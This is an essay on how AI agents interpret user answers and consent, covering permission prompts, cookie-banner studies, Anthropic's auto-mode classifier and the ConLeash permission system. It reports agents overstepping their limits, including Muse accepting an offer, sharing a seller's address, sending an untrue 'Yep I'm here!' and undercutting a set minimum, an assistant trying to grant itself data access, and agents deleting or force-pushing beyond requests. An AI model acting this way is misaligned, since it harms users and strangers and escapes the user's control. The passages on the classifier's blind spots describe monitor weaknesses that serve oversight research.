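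Among the 62 students who completed the task correctly, the average student ticked 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of them without the list. Ticking a box is easy, so some of the other 7.6 were probably minor or suggested by the list. However, the students also ranked their ten most important objectives, and 71% had failed to write down at least one of their top five. One in ten had missed the objective they ranked highest. The list may have influenced the ranking too, but it seems unlikely that so many students ranked something they had never cared about among their main reasons for choosing a school just because they saw it on the list.

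An agent can get people to name some of what they left out without showing them any options. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), people listed more objectives, of the same quality, when they saw the names of categories to think about. Challenging them to do better also worked if they were warned that they had missed something important. Giving them sample objectives helped less. Category names also suggest where to look without suggesting an answer.

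With the forty contracts, the agent could begin by asking, "What should happen to the old contracts, if anything?" Its principal types, "Keep the signed ones until the audit. The drafts can go." The agent then asks whether anything else matters, such as deadlines or other people who use the files, and she remembers that a colleague is still negotiating one of the drafts. The agent finds 26 drafts, including that one and two others that somebody edited this week. It now shows her own words back to her, with a question about the only part that is still unclear:

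| "Which drafts can go?" |
|---|
| All except the one your colleague is negotiating |
| All except that one and the two edited this week |
| None yet |
| Something else (type here) |

The list can't omit the audit, because she has already mentioned it. It also reminds her of the recently edited drafts, which she might not have thought of while typing. It may still lack the answer she wants to give to the new question, so it needs the free-text line. The options can also influence her, but the agent can compare her choice with her original answer. If she picks "None yet" after typing "the drafts can go", the agent can see that her answer has changed. It can't tell whether the list reminded her of a good reason or just made her nervous, so it should ask.

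This format's main weakness is that people tend to agree when an AI tells them what they meant. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,800 Americans on topics such as the most important national issue and their main source of news. For a third of them, a chatbot sorted each free answer into a category and asked whether the category was right. People said yes 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the question. Human coders who read the same kind of answers agreed with the chatbot's category only 61% to 91% of the time.

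People know what they meant better than a coder does, so they may have been right in some of these cases. But they chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders thought it applied to between 10% and 40% of answers. Barari and colleagues conclude that people were inclined to say yes. The chatbot was based on GPT-3. Current models would sort the answers more accurately, but that wouldn't make people more willing to object when a model is wrong.

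The agent can reduce this problem by offering two or more readings of her answer, as in the list above, instead of asking "So I should delete all the drafts, right?" It can also ask her to say more. Another third of Barari and colleagues' respondents got follow-up questions like this, which made their opinions more specific and better explained. But the average interview took six minutes instead of three, and people liked it slightly less.

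If the agent reverses the order, offering Delete, Archive and Leave before asking, "Is there anything else I should know?", many people will just click an option and answer "no". The table compares the two orders.

| Problem | Open question, then list | List, then open question |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer is missing from the list | She gives it before she sees the list | She has to notice the gap and type it |
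| The options suggest an answer | They can affect only her later answer | They can affect both answers |
| She forgets something | The list can remind her | The list can remind her before she types |
| She agrees with a wrong reading of her words | This can happen when she confirms | Less likely, because she picks before the agent interprets anything |
| She can't put her preference into words | She may struggle until the list appears | She can start by clicking |

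Starting with a list makes more sense for choices such as flights, where the agent already knows the options. It is also reasonable when little depends on the answer, since few people want to write a sentence about whether a report should be a PDF. A free answer about the contracts is worth the extra minute of typing.

Neither order is likely to prevent the drop in checking that *Is That Clear?* found. A two-step exchange might even make it worse, because the principal has discussed the contracts twice and has more reason to think the matter is settled. The agent should therefore compare its final plan with her first answer before acting, and look for conflicts such as a signed contract that somebody named "draft".

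## When choosing an option counts as consent

An agent can predict exactly what its principal wants and still have no right to do it. It may correctly predict that the owner of the forty contracts would like her old drafts gone, but she hasn't given it permission to delete them. Similarly, a neighbour who rightly guesses that she wants her hedge cut should still ask before doing it.

A preference is a person's ranking of possible outcomes, and a choice is what she picks from the options offered. Permission is the status an action has when the agent may do it, and consent gives the action that status. Dougherty's encyclopedia article *Consent* describes consent as releasing people from duties. Software designers also use "permission" in a different sense, for a setting that makes an action technically possible. An agent with access to a folder, for example, can delete files even if nobody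 has said it may.

The owner may want the drafts gone but withhold consent because she wants to look through them first. Or she may have no preference and tell the agent it can do anything with them. Someone who compares two chatbot responses for a developer makes a choice but doesn't give permission for anything.

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, also distinguish authorising a plan from merely assenting to it. Authorising a plan means using one's own authority to give someone else the right to carry it out, and taking on some responsibility for what they then do. A patient who gives in to a doctor's order has assented to it without authorising it. The same is probably true of a user who clicks "Continue" because it is the only way back to her work.

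Philosophers disagree about whether a person has to express consent. Alexander, Hurd and Westen hold in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that consent is an attitude, which can exist without anyone else knowing. Neil Manson in effect argues in *Permissive consent* that nobody can complete an act of consent in their head. An AI agent can't read attitudes, so on either view it has to rely on what people click and type. If consent is an attitude, a click is only evidence of it and can be misleading, whereas if consent is an act, the click may be the consent itself, and the agent still has to work out how much it covers.

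### What makes consent valid

Faden and Beauchamp give four conditions for consent: the person substantially understands what she is doing, other people do not substantially control her, she acts intentionally, and she authorises somebody to proceed. Their definition is for medicine and research, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks the same idea applies to ordinary dealings such as shopping or taking clothes to the cleaners. In *Some limits of informed consent*, she regards such transactions as acceptable only if everyone takes part willingly and knows how the others' actions will affect them.

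People can understand what they are consenting to without having it explained. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a doctor undergoing a familiar procedure can give well-informed consent although nobody has told her anything. The understanding doesn't have to be complete either. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives the example of an experimental vaccine, which people can validly consent to even though the trial is meant to find out what nobody yet knows about it.

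The person must also be able to refuse. O'Neill gives the examples of prisoners and soldiers, who may understand a request but can't turn it down. She argues that consent matters mainly as an assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person, and she would let people control how much information they receive and whether their consent continues. People can't take back their consent to some actions once they are done, such as the removal of an appendix. An agent can't unsend a message either, though it can restore a file from an archive.

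Pressure short of coercion is harder to judge. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, proposes that a nudge undermines consent exactly when nobody could justify it to the person nudged. By that test, a developer who makes "Allow always" the large blue button should be able to justify that choice to users. "So that we interrupt you less" is a better justification than "so that you share more data".

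Consent also has a definite scope. Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, notes that a patient who agrees to surgery on her ear has not agreed to surgery on her leg, and that someone who lets one visitor into her home has not let in another. Within that scope, every act of consent still permits countless variations. If someone asks for five red apples, any five red apples will do, but four apples or green ones won't.

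A refusal does not have to meet the conditions for valid consent. *Contentment is not consent* (2026), an article about the confinement of disabled people, stresses that an objection counts even when the person could not have given valid consent. An agent should therefore stop when its principal tells it to, without first checking whether she has understood the plan, but it should not defer in the same way to a "yes" from someone who has misunderstood it.

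### The argument from bundled options

These conditions support an argument against treating a choice from a menu as consent:

1. Consent covers only what a person understands herself to be allowing.
2. A menu offers fixed bundles of actions, and each bundle may be wider or narrower than what she is willing to allow.
3. When no bundle matches, she picks the nearest one.
4. So her pick is not consent to everything in the bundle.

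The support for premise 1 is that people always consent to an action under some description. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) argues that this consent does not carry over to other descriptions, even closely related ones, or to the action's consequences. Her later article applies this to Alder Hey, an English hospital where some parents had consented to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies and then learned that doctors had removed organs. O'Neill thinks the parents were right that they had not consented to this, even though organs are made of tissue. Another argument concerns control. In the chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle*, Dougherty observes that controlling whether they consent has little value to people unless they also control what they consent to.

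But premise 1 is too strong as stated. Manson imagines a patient who lets a clinician take her blood, not knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. She can't have understood herself to be allowing the use of a Scottish syringe, yet the clinician has done nothing wrong. Manson explains that a person can permit an action that has features she knows nothing about, even though she can't agree to something she knows nothing about.

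Manson thinks consent can be valid even if the person would have refused had she known more. In one of his examples, a woman validly consents to casual sex with a man who takes it as a sign of commitment and pesters her for weeks. So it isn't enough to repair the premise by saying that consent covers an unknown feature if the person would have consented anyway. A better repair uses another of his points, that people can make an exception to one of their rights and leave the others in place. Consent then covers the ordinary ways of doing what the person understood, but not something that affects a separate interest, such as who may come to her home.

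The argument also has a gap between premise 3 and the conclusion. Suppose an agent offers a button marked "Tidy this folder", which archives old files, renames the rest and empties the recycle bin. The owner knows about the archiving and renaming, but not about the bin. She dislikes the renaming but clicks anyway because the other buttons are worse. She has consented to the renaming, as people consent to a long commute when they accept a job, but not to emptying the bin. A mismatch between the nearest bundle and what she wants therefore doesn't by itself show a lack of consent, and the argument succeeds only for the parts of a bundle that she didn't know about.

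When the bundle is narrower than what she would allow, the agent does less than it could have, which may annoy her but does not wrong her.

### Forms, refusals and broad grants

Hospitals and banks collect consent on printed forms, and most people regard it as valid. If fixed wording ruled out consent, very little modern medicine would be legitimate. Some evidence suggests that the public also accepts fairly general wording. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, about 220 people judged the consent of a fictional woman who gave eggs to research. Their average acceptance of her consent, on a seven-point scale, was 6.49 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when the information was broad, and 4.87 when she had received none. Onlookers' ratings can't settle whether consent is valid, but these people evidently thought that detail improved consent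 without being necessary for it.

A surgical consent form usually describes one operation on one person, and somebody is there to answer questions. Consent forms work badly when people sign them as a formality, which Faden and Beauchamp say health workers call "consenting the patient". O'Neill doesn't think more boxes would help, because a person who has to tick twenty of them stops reading. She would give a short description first, with more detail for anyone who asks. An AI agent could do the same by describing its plan briefly and offering a button that shows exactly which files it will touch.

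Even when nobody has to click, a click counts as consent only if the person knows that she can refuse and what will happen if she does. O'Neill describes patients who accept treatment because they wrongly believe there are no other options. She also warns against treating silence as consent, since people fail to object for many reasons, including not having noticed. A prompt with a clear "No" mostly addresses this worry, unless it returns every five minutes until the user gives in.

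Defenders of menus can also point out that compliance with free wording is hard to check. An agent can learn something about what its user wants from "Be sensible with my address", but another program can't easily check whether a particular message complies. Checking a fixed permission is much simpler. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* describes such an arrangement, in which Meta's agent, Muse, proposes an action and a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Easier checking is a good reason to store permissions in a fixed form. But if the user misunderstood a permission, she didn't consent to it, however precisely it was recorded.

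The most serious difficulty for the argument is that people can knowingly give very broad permission. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could give informed consent to her doctor making every decision about her treatment. Manson makes a similar point about biobanks, which store human samples for research that nobody has yet planned. A donor can permit a certain kind of research without knowing which studies will use her sample, but this doesn't permit the biobank to sell her data or pass it to the police. So "Allow always" can be valid consent if the person choosing it understands how much it covers.

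Consent can also lapse over time, even if nobody withdraws it. Manson asks whether an invitation to kiss still stands if the person invited leaves the room and comes back after a bike ride, a week's holiday or twenty years. Similarly, a user who clicked "Always" in spring, when she was selling one old lamp, may not have meant it to cover selling the contents of her late mother's house in autumn.

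### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, the Toronto content creator Matt Robb let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. The fullest account is an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave him Robb's home address and arranged a pickup, all without telling Robb. The keyboard was listed for 15 Canadian dollars, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which also gives the times. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 in the evening. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", which was untrue. He left angry at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

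Robb at first said he had approved none of this. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that he added a detail after going through the records with Meta: Muse had offered him a choice between one-time and permanent permission to message buyers, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing a pickup address he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting an offer.

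EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* reports a Meta executive's statement that the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb's complaint is compatible with that finding. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish actual consent from consent that satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, a nineteen-year-old decides after careful thought to give her twin a kidney, in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent isn't valid under the rules. Robb's case is the reverse, because under Meta's rules he had given a wider permission than he thought he was giving.

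How much wider depends on which of Muse's actions one considers, because "sending a message" was an accurate description of all of them.

| What Muse did by sending messages | Did Robb's "Always" cover it? |
|---|---|
| Answered questions about the keyboard | Yes, this is what he had in mind |
| Gave out the pickup address | Arguably, since he had put it in the template |
| Accepted an offer | Doubtful: he expected Muse to ask, but he had also given it a sale to handle |
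| Agreed to a visit that evening | No, unless he knew that messages could commit him to one |
| Told the buyer that he was at home | No |

The prompt named a channel, but Robb was thinking of a purpose. Accepting the offer is the hardest action to classify. Asking a friend to sell a keyboard arguably lets the friend agree to a reasonable price, and Robb could have told Muse if he wanted the final say. But an agent that can sell things only by sending messages should not treat permission to send messages as permission to sell. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* makes a similar point, that a user can authorise a conversation without approving every decision the agent makes in it.

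The pickup is easier to judge, because it falls outside Robb's consent on both views of what sets the scope of consent. On the principle that Dougherty examines, the scope depends on what the person meant to allow, and Robb did not mean to allow a stranger at his door. On a rival view, it depends on the evidence the other party has, or would have after taking reasonable care. Robb's click covered messages, which counts in Muse's favour. But Muse could have found out with one question whether he would be at home, and a visit affects his safety in a way that a reply about the keyboard's condition does not.

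Muse also made a mistake unrelated to scope. For a different item, it suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error. An agent shouldn't ignore an explicit limit, whatever counts as consent. By contrast, a clearer prompt, which Robb says Meta has promised, might have prevented the misunderstanding over the keyboard.

By November, Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) was telling users that "Each yes covers only what you approved". That leaves open how to describe what the user approved, which was the problem in Robb's case. Meta also requires approval for every purchase, but users can give standing permission for other tasks. A sale can commit a person just as firmly as a purchase, and may also bring a stranger to their home.

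### Two good options and no way to do nothing

Suppose an agent asks the owner of the contracts, "Should I archive them or compress them into one file?" Both options are harmless, and she understands them. She clicks "Archive", but she would have chosen to leave the folder alone if the agent had offered that.

The argument from bundled options doesn't apply, because nothing was hidden in the option she chose. But she may have lacked the power to refuse, since the question offers two actions and no option to do nothing. Her click was consent if she knew she could close the window and leave the contracts where they were. If she thought she had to pick one, she chose between two actions without authorising the agent to act at all.

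In *From pain gaslighting to gender biases in women's accounts of hysteroscopy*, a study of how women describe an examination of the womb, one woman said she had later learned of at least one other option that nobody had discussed with her. She thought she would have preferred it, and felt "rather aggrieved and let down". She had agreed to the procedure and may have understood it well enough, but she decided without knowing what else she could have chosen.

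An agent can't be required to list every alternative, since it won't have thought of them all. But it can be required to offer the option of doing nothing, which it always knows about and which the owner is entitled to if she never answers. A survey that omits an opt-out option gets misleading data, but an agent that omits this option may have no permission to act on the answer. The omission is a slight wrong when the question is about archiving, which is easy to reverse, but it would be a serious one if the agent asked, "Delete the drafts or delete everything?"

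### A remark that an agent took as an instruction

An AI can also misjudge how much a free answer authorizes. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a test in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team's assistant could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was tomorrow. Instead of filing a request, the assistant tried to grant the access itself.

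The tester had mentioned a problem, and the assistant treated the remark as permission to solve it by any means it had. A written instruction can cover several actions, just as a button can. "Tidy the project folder" might include renaming files, deleting them or emailing colleagues to ask which ones they need. With a menu, the developer or the model decides what each option includes before the person chooses, but when she gives an instruction in her own words, the agent decides what it includes afterwards, when she is no longer looking.

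Vuppala also imagines an employee, Emily, who asks, "Can you just give me access?" An agent that grants it has understood her perfectly but still does wrong, because the access isn't hers to give. Manson illustrates the general point with parents, who can consent to treatment for their own children but not for anybody else's. Better interpretation can't fix this, so Vuppala would have the application itself refuse the change, whatever the agent believes Emily wants. For the request she is allowed to make, the agent shows her exactly what it will submit. Her confirmation covers only that submission and expires if it isn't used.

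A free answer has one advantage in a dispute. If the agent records the principal's own sentence, anyone can compare what she wrote with what the agent did. A log entry that reads "Marketplace messages: always allowed" contains only the developer's description, and Robb had to explain afterwards what he had taken it to mean. After the failed pickup he gave Muse a rule in his own words, which Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user's address* quotes: "don't agree to pickup unless you check with me". The rule is short and hard to misread, and it sets the limit he wanted, which neither one-time nor permanent permission to send messages did.

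### What each kind of answer can establish

| What the person gives | What it can establish | What the agent still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A yes to a described action | Permission to do that action, in any ordinary way, once | Whether the description left out something that affects her other interests |
| A standing rule, such as "Allow always" | Permission for a whole class of actions, if she understood how wide it was | Where the class ends, and whether she still means it |
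| An instruction in her own words | A goal, and whatever limits she thought to state | Which actions serve the goal, and which of them she would want to hear about first |

Choosing one of several options counts as consent only if each option describes what the agent would do and one of them is to do nothing. Otherwise the choice shows which option the user likes best, and the agent still has to ask whether it may go ahead.

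When it is unclear how much a person's yes covers, it is safer for the agent to read it narrowly if the action can't be undone or affects something she wasn't asked about, such as her home or her money. If the agent did this for every action, it would ask too many questions, and people who are asked too many approve without reading. For small, reversible steps, the agent can reasonably rely on the instruction it has.

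The owner of the contracts gave only an instruction when she typed that the drafts could go. The agent might reply that it will move 23 named drafts to the recycle bin, where they will stay for thirty days, and offer to leave them alone instead. If she then agrees to the move, she consents to that action but not to emptying the bin.

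## What happens when people answer permission prompts

A carefully worded permission prompt does little for someone who approves it without reading. Websites had this problem before AI agents did. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed. Soon afterwards, about 62% of popular websites in Europe showed a banner about cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise people and often to track them.

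### Cookie banners

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested different cookie banners on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. One version listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, each with a box to tick. When the boxes started empty, two of the 1,239 visitors who either accepted or declined everything chose to accept (0.16%). When they started ticked, 83.55% accepted. The gap was even wider among about three million visitors to 2,000 sites recorded by Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to websites, where 5.6% accepted with empty boxes and 98.8% with ticked ones.

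Neither figure is good evidence of how many visitors wanted tracking. Most people seem to have pressed the button without touching the boxes, so their answer was whatever the site had filled in. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked a banner said they did it because the banner distracted them from the website. Sixteen said the site wouldn't work otherwise, so they may not have known they could refuse.

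Even a button's appearance affected how many people pressed it. On a banner whose only button was "Accept", 39% of mobile visitors pressed it when it was a plain text link and 51% when it had a contrasting colour.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020), forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent banners to the sites they visited during their ordinary browsing. Removing "Reject all" from the first page, so that people had to open a second page to refuse, raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The researchers also scanned 680 popular British sites and found that only 12.6% had a "Reject all" button that took no more clicks than "Accept all".

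Putting detailed choices on the first page, by purpose or by company, lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 points. But people selected particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 responses (1.3%). The detail seems to have lowered acceptance mainly by informing people. For example, someone who sees a long list of unfamiliar companies may decide to reject them all.

Afterwards, the researchers showed people a chart of their answers. Eleven disagreed that the answers matched their ideal settings, and another 11 agreed only somewhat. The most common explanation was the design of the banners, including how often they appeared. The sample was small, young and well educated, though such people should have coped with the banners better than most.

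A website usually gains when a visitor accepts, whereas an agent's permission prompt is meant to protect the person reading it. But both questions interrupt people who are trying to do something else, and "yes" is the quickest way back to it.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude asks them to approve a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time.

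Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click without reading, but the figure alone isn't enough evidence for that. If 99 in every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 99% of them. To tell whether people are reading, we would need to know how often they approve the dangerous commands.

The contrast with plans is suggestive, but it doesn't test how the form of a question affects answers. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and more depends on it, since a bad plan can waste an afternoon. Plans also come up far less often than permission prompts, which a developer may see dozens or hundreds of times a day. Some people who reject a plan may only want one step changed. Someone who has approved a plan has already agreed in outline to many of the commands that follow, so it would be strange if they refused 39% of those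 as well. To isolate the effect of format, a researcher would have to show the same set of actions to some users as one plan and to others as a series of prompts.

People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, so they run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

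### Dangerous commands in front of paid testers

To find out how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The researchers then tested the same commands on auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

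| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check stopped 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands that the check missed, and the other 110 got past both.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed level. Fatigue might not explain the whole decline, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by approving faster. And fatigue can't be the main problem, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

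The testers had no files of their own at risk, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The owner of the forty contracts might look harder at a command that deletes them. But she would see it among many harmless commands, and may know less than a professional tester about what it does.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default in its product. Judging the check also requires knowing both the 89% and the share of safe commands it blocked, because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic does not report that share for this study.

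The nearest figure for needless blocks is in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, which reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's own employees. In an outside check, *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,435 actions from developers' everyday sessions through auto mode. It blocked seven, and the researchers judged only one of those blocks wrong. Needless blocks therefore appear to be rare, although both figures come from different sets of actions than the 89%. A needless block also disrupts work fairly little, because Claude looks for another way to do the task and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

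The check looked worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic's researchers conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The later study suggests that few people review actions that carefully, at least when the files belong to someone else.

There is also some evidence from real use, in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who kept manual approval may, for example, have been doing riskier work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

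### How the automated check reads consent

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit files in the current project without further review. Riskier actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

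The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons more carefully about anything it has blocked. The quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed harmful actions in return for fewer interruptions, and a company with more cautious customers might have chosen differently.

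The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. This narrow reading suits actions that can't be undone.

Even so, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something in the conversation for the user's consent. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project. With the prompt removed in auto mode, the classifier has to decide how much an instruction covers, and the user usually doesn't see the decision.

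### Building options of different breadths

Li and colleagues try to get more out of each answer with ConLeash, a system they published in May 2026. It replaces the single "Always allow" button with several permissions of different breadths. The usual button often covers a whole tool, so someone who clicks it to let an agent email one report may also be allowing the agent to send any file to anyone.

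ConLeash sits between the agent and its tools and intercepts each tool call, which is a request to use a tool in a particular way. It handles the request in four steps:

1. A language model describes the call with four labels: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (reading, writing, deleting or running a program).
2. A separate program compares this description with the user's rules. It blocks the call if a prohibition applies, and lets it go ahead if an earlier permission covers it.
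3. If the rules don't settle the matter, ConLeash asks the user, offering permissions that range from this exact case to broader ones.
4. If she chooses a standing permission, ConLeash stores it as a new rule.

The comparison in the second step is exact. Let a call $c$ have source $s_c$, destination $d_c$, sensitivity $t_c$ and effects $e_c$, and let an existing permission $p$ have the same four labels. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the permission covers the call exactly when it is at least as broad on all four:

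$$p \text{ covers } c \iff s_c \preceq s_p,\quad d_c \preceq d_p,\quad t_c \preceq t_p \quad\text{and}\quad e_c \preceq e_p$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means "is no broader than". Access to one file is narrower than access to its folder, which is narrower than access to the whole computer, and read-only access is narrower than access to read and write.

Suppose an agent wants to read one draft contract to see whether anyone has signed it. The source is that file, the destination is the agent's working memory, the file isn't sensitive, and the effect is reading. ConLeash builds the broader options by widening the source, first to everything in the drafts folder and then to everything in the contracts folder. The owner chooses the drafts folder. The table shows how that choice would affect later calls.

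| What the agent tries next | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read another ordinary draft | Goes ahead | The permission is broad enough on all four labels |
| Read a signed contract in another folder | New question | Different source |
| Delete a draft | New question | She allowed only reading |
| Email a draft to a customer | New question | Different destination |
| Read a draft that she has marked as sensitive | New question | She allowed only ordinary files |

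The sensitivity label follows the data. If the agent puts a sensitive file into an archive, ConLeash treats the archive as sensitive too, so the agent can't avoid a rule against emailing the file by compressing it first.

These labels would separate many actions that a button for a whole tool groups together, but they don't capture what an action commits the user to. In the Muse case, a reply about the keyboard's condition would have had much the same source, destination and effect as a promise that the buyer could collect it that evening. ConLeash might have prompted Matt Robb before Muse gave out the address, if he had marked it as sensitive, but it probably wouldn't have prompted him before Muse accepted the offer.

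The descriptions also depend on a language model, which took 4.7 seconds per call. If the model labels a call wrongly, the later steps apply the rules correctly but to the wrong description.

### What sixteen people did with the options

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, using recordings of agents at work. Each person handled three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual Allow, Deny and Always Allow buttons. In four of the six tasks, the agent went too far, for example by sending confidential revenue figures to outsiders.

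People chose standing permissions in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual buttons. Li and colleagues see this as good for security as well as convenience, because every standing permission in ConLeash had a limit and the agent had to ask again before crossing it. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls go ahead without a prompt because an earlier permission covered them.

People may well be more willing to grant a permission when they can see its limits, but the difference could also come partly from the number of buttons. Someone who clicked at random would grant a standing permission a third of the time with the usual three buttons, and 60% of the time if the prompt offered "Allow once", "Deny" and three standing permissions of different breadths.

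The result also does not show whether people granted the right amount of access. A folder is safer than the whole computer, but it is still too much for someone who meant to allow only one file. The main results cover what people clicked and how they felt about the system, not how often they stopped the harmful steps, which Anthropic's study measured.

Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. The researchers were evaluating their own system, and one of them moderated each session over video, which may have made participants judge it more favorably. With so few people, the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study.

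### Rules in the user's own words

ConLeash also accepts free text. A user can type a rule such as "never send files outside the project folder to other people", and the system turns it into a prohibition that no later click can override. One request to a language model produces a draft of the formal rule, and a separate request produces test cases, which are actions the rule should block or allow. If the draft gets any of them wrong, the system tries again.

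Each of the 16 participants wrote rules for three more tasks, this time with a live agent. ConLeash compiled and enforced 45 of the 48. The other three were too vague for it. One was "don't touch my photos", which a person would find fairly clear.

The tasks already specified what participants should protect. In one, the agent was not supposed to read a tax document called w2.pdf, and the participant only had to put this into words. So the 45 successes show that ConLeash can usually enforce a stated limit, but not that people would think of the limits they need. Bond and colleagues' business students forgot many of the objectives they later called important.

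The formal language also restricts what people can say. It cannot express time limits such as "allow for today", and it could not enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it doesn't distinguish addresses inside a company from those outside. ConLeash could forbid deleting anything in the contract owner's folder of signed contracts, but she would have to remember to lift the rule herself after the audit. An open-ended question still lets her state the limit, even if the software can enforce only part of it.

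Most people who write rules for an agent today get weaker protection than this. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor let users write instructions in a plain text file. The agent reads the file, but nothing outside the agent makes it obey. Rules enforced by separate software usually require a configuration file or some programming, so ordinary users tend to end up with the least reliable kind.

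### Better options or fewer questions

Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026 and counted how each involves people in security decisions.

| Mechanism | Systems that have it |
|---|---|
| Settings for what the agent can reach, such as folders or websites | 16 |
| Approval of actions while the agent works | 15 |
| Written rules | 14 |
| Automated comparison of actions with the user's request | 0 |
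| Labels that users attach to data to show how far to trust it | 0 |

They infer that companies have learned from experience to keep people involved. All three also worked on ConLeash, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Companies' practice has since changed. Auto mode compares an agent's actions with what the user asked for, which is close to the fourth row. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

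The case for fewer questions is strongest when an action is dangerous whoever the user is. Publishing a company's passwords is a mistake for nearly everybody, so a classifier can block it with little information about the particular user. People are bad at catching such commands among dozens of routine ones. Running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can't reach anything important, also reduces the need to ask. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

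But a classifier can't enforce a limit the user has never mentioned. In the sessions they replayed, Li and colleagues counted 291 actions that went beyond what the user had already allowed. Auto mode approved 285 of them, including one in which an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. ConLeash flagged 278. The test favoured ConLeash, because the researchers used its own labels to define going too far, and many users might not have minded these actions. Auto mode is meant to stop actions that are risky in themselves, so Li and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary.

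The number of extra questions looks bearable. Flagging 278 actions over 50 sessions means asking between five and six times, on average, in a session of about 29 tool calls. That is far fewer questions than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers had almost stopped refusing anything. But a longer session would bring more questions, and ConLeash would also need to ask for the first permission of each kind.

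With scoped options, the principal sets limits that the software enforces. Her control depends on how much attention she gives each question and on which distinctions the designers let her make. With an automated check, she controls the agent mainly through her instructions, and a classifier determines what they allow. This may be safer, but it gives her less say over the many harmless actions she would have wanted done differently.

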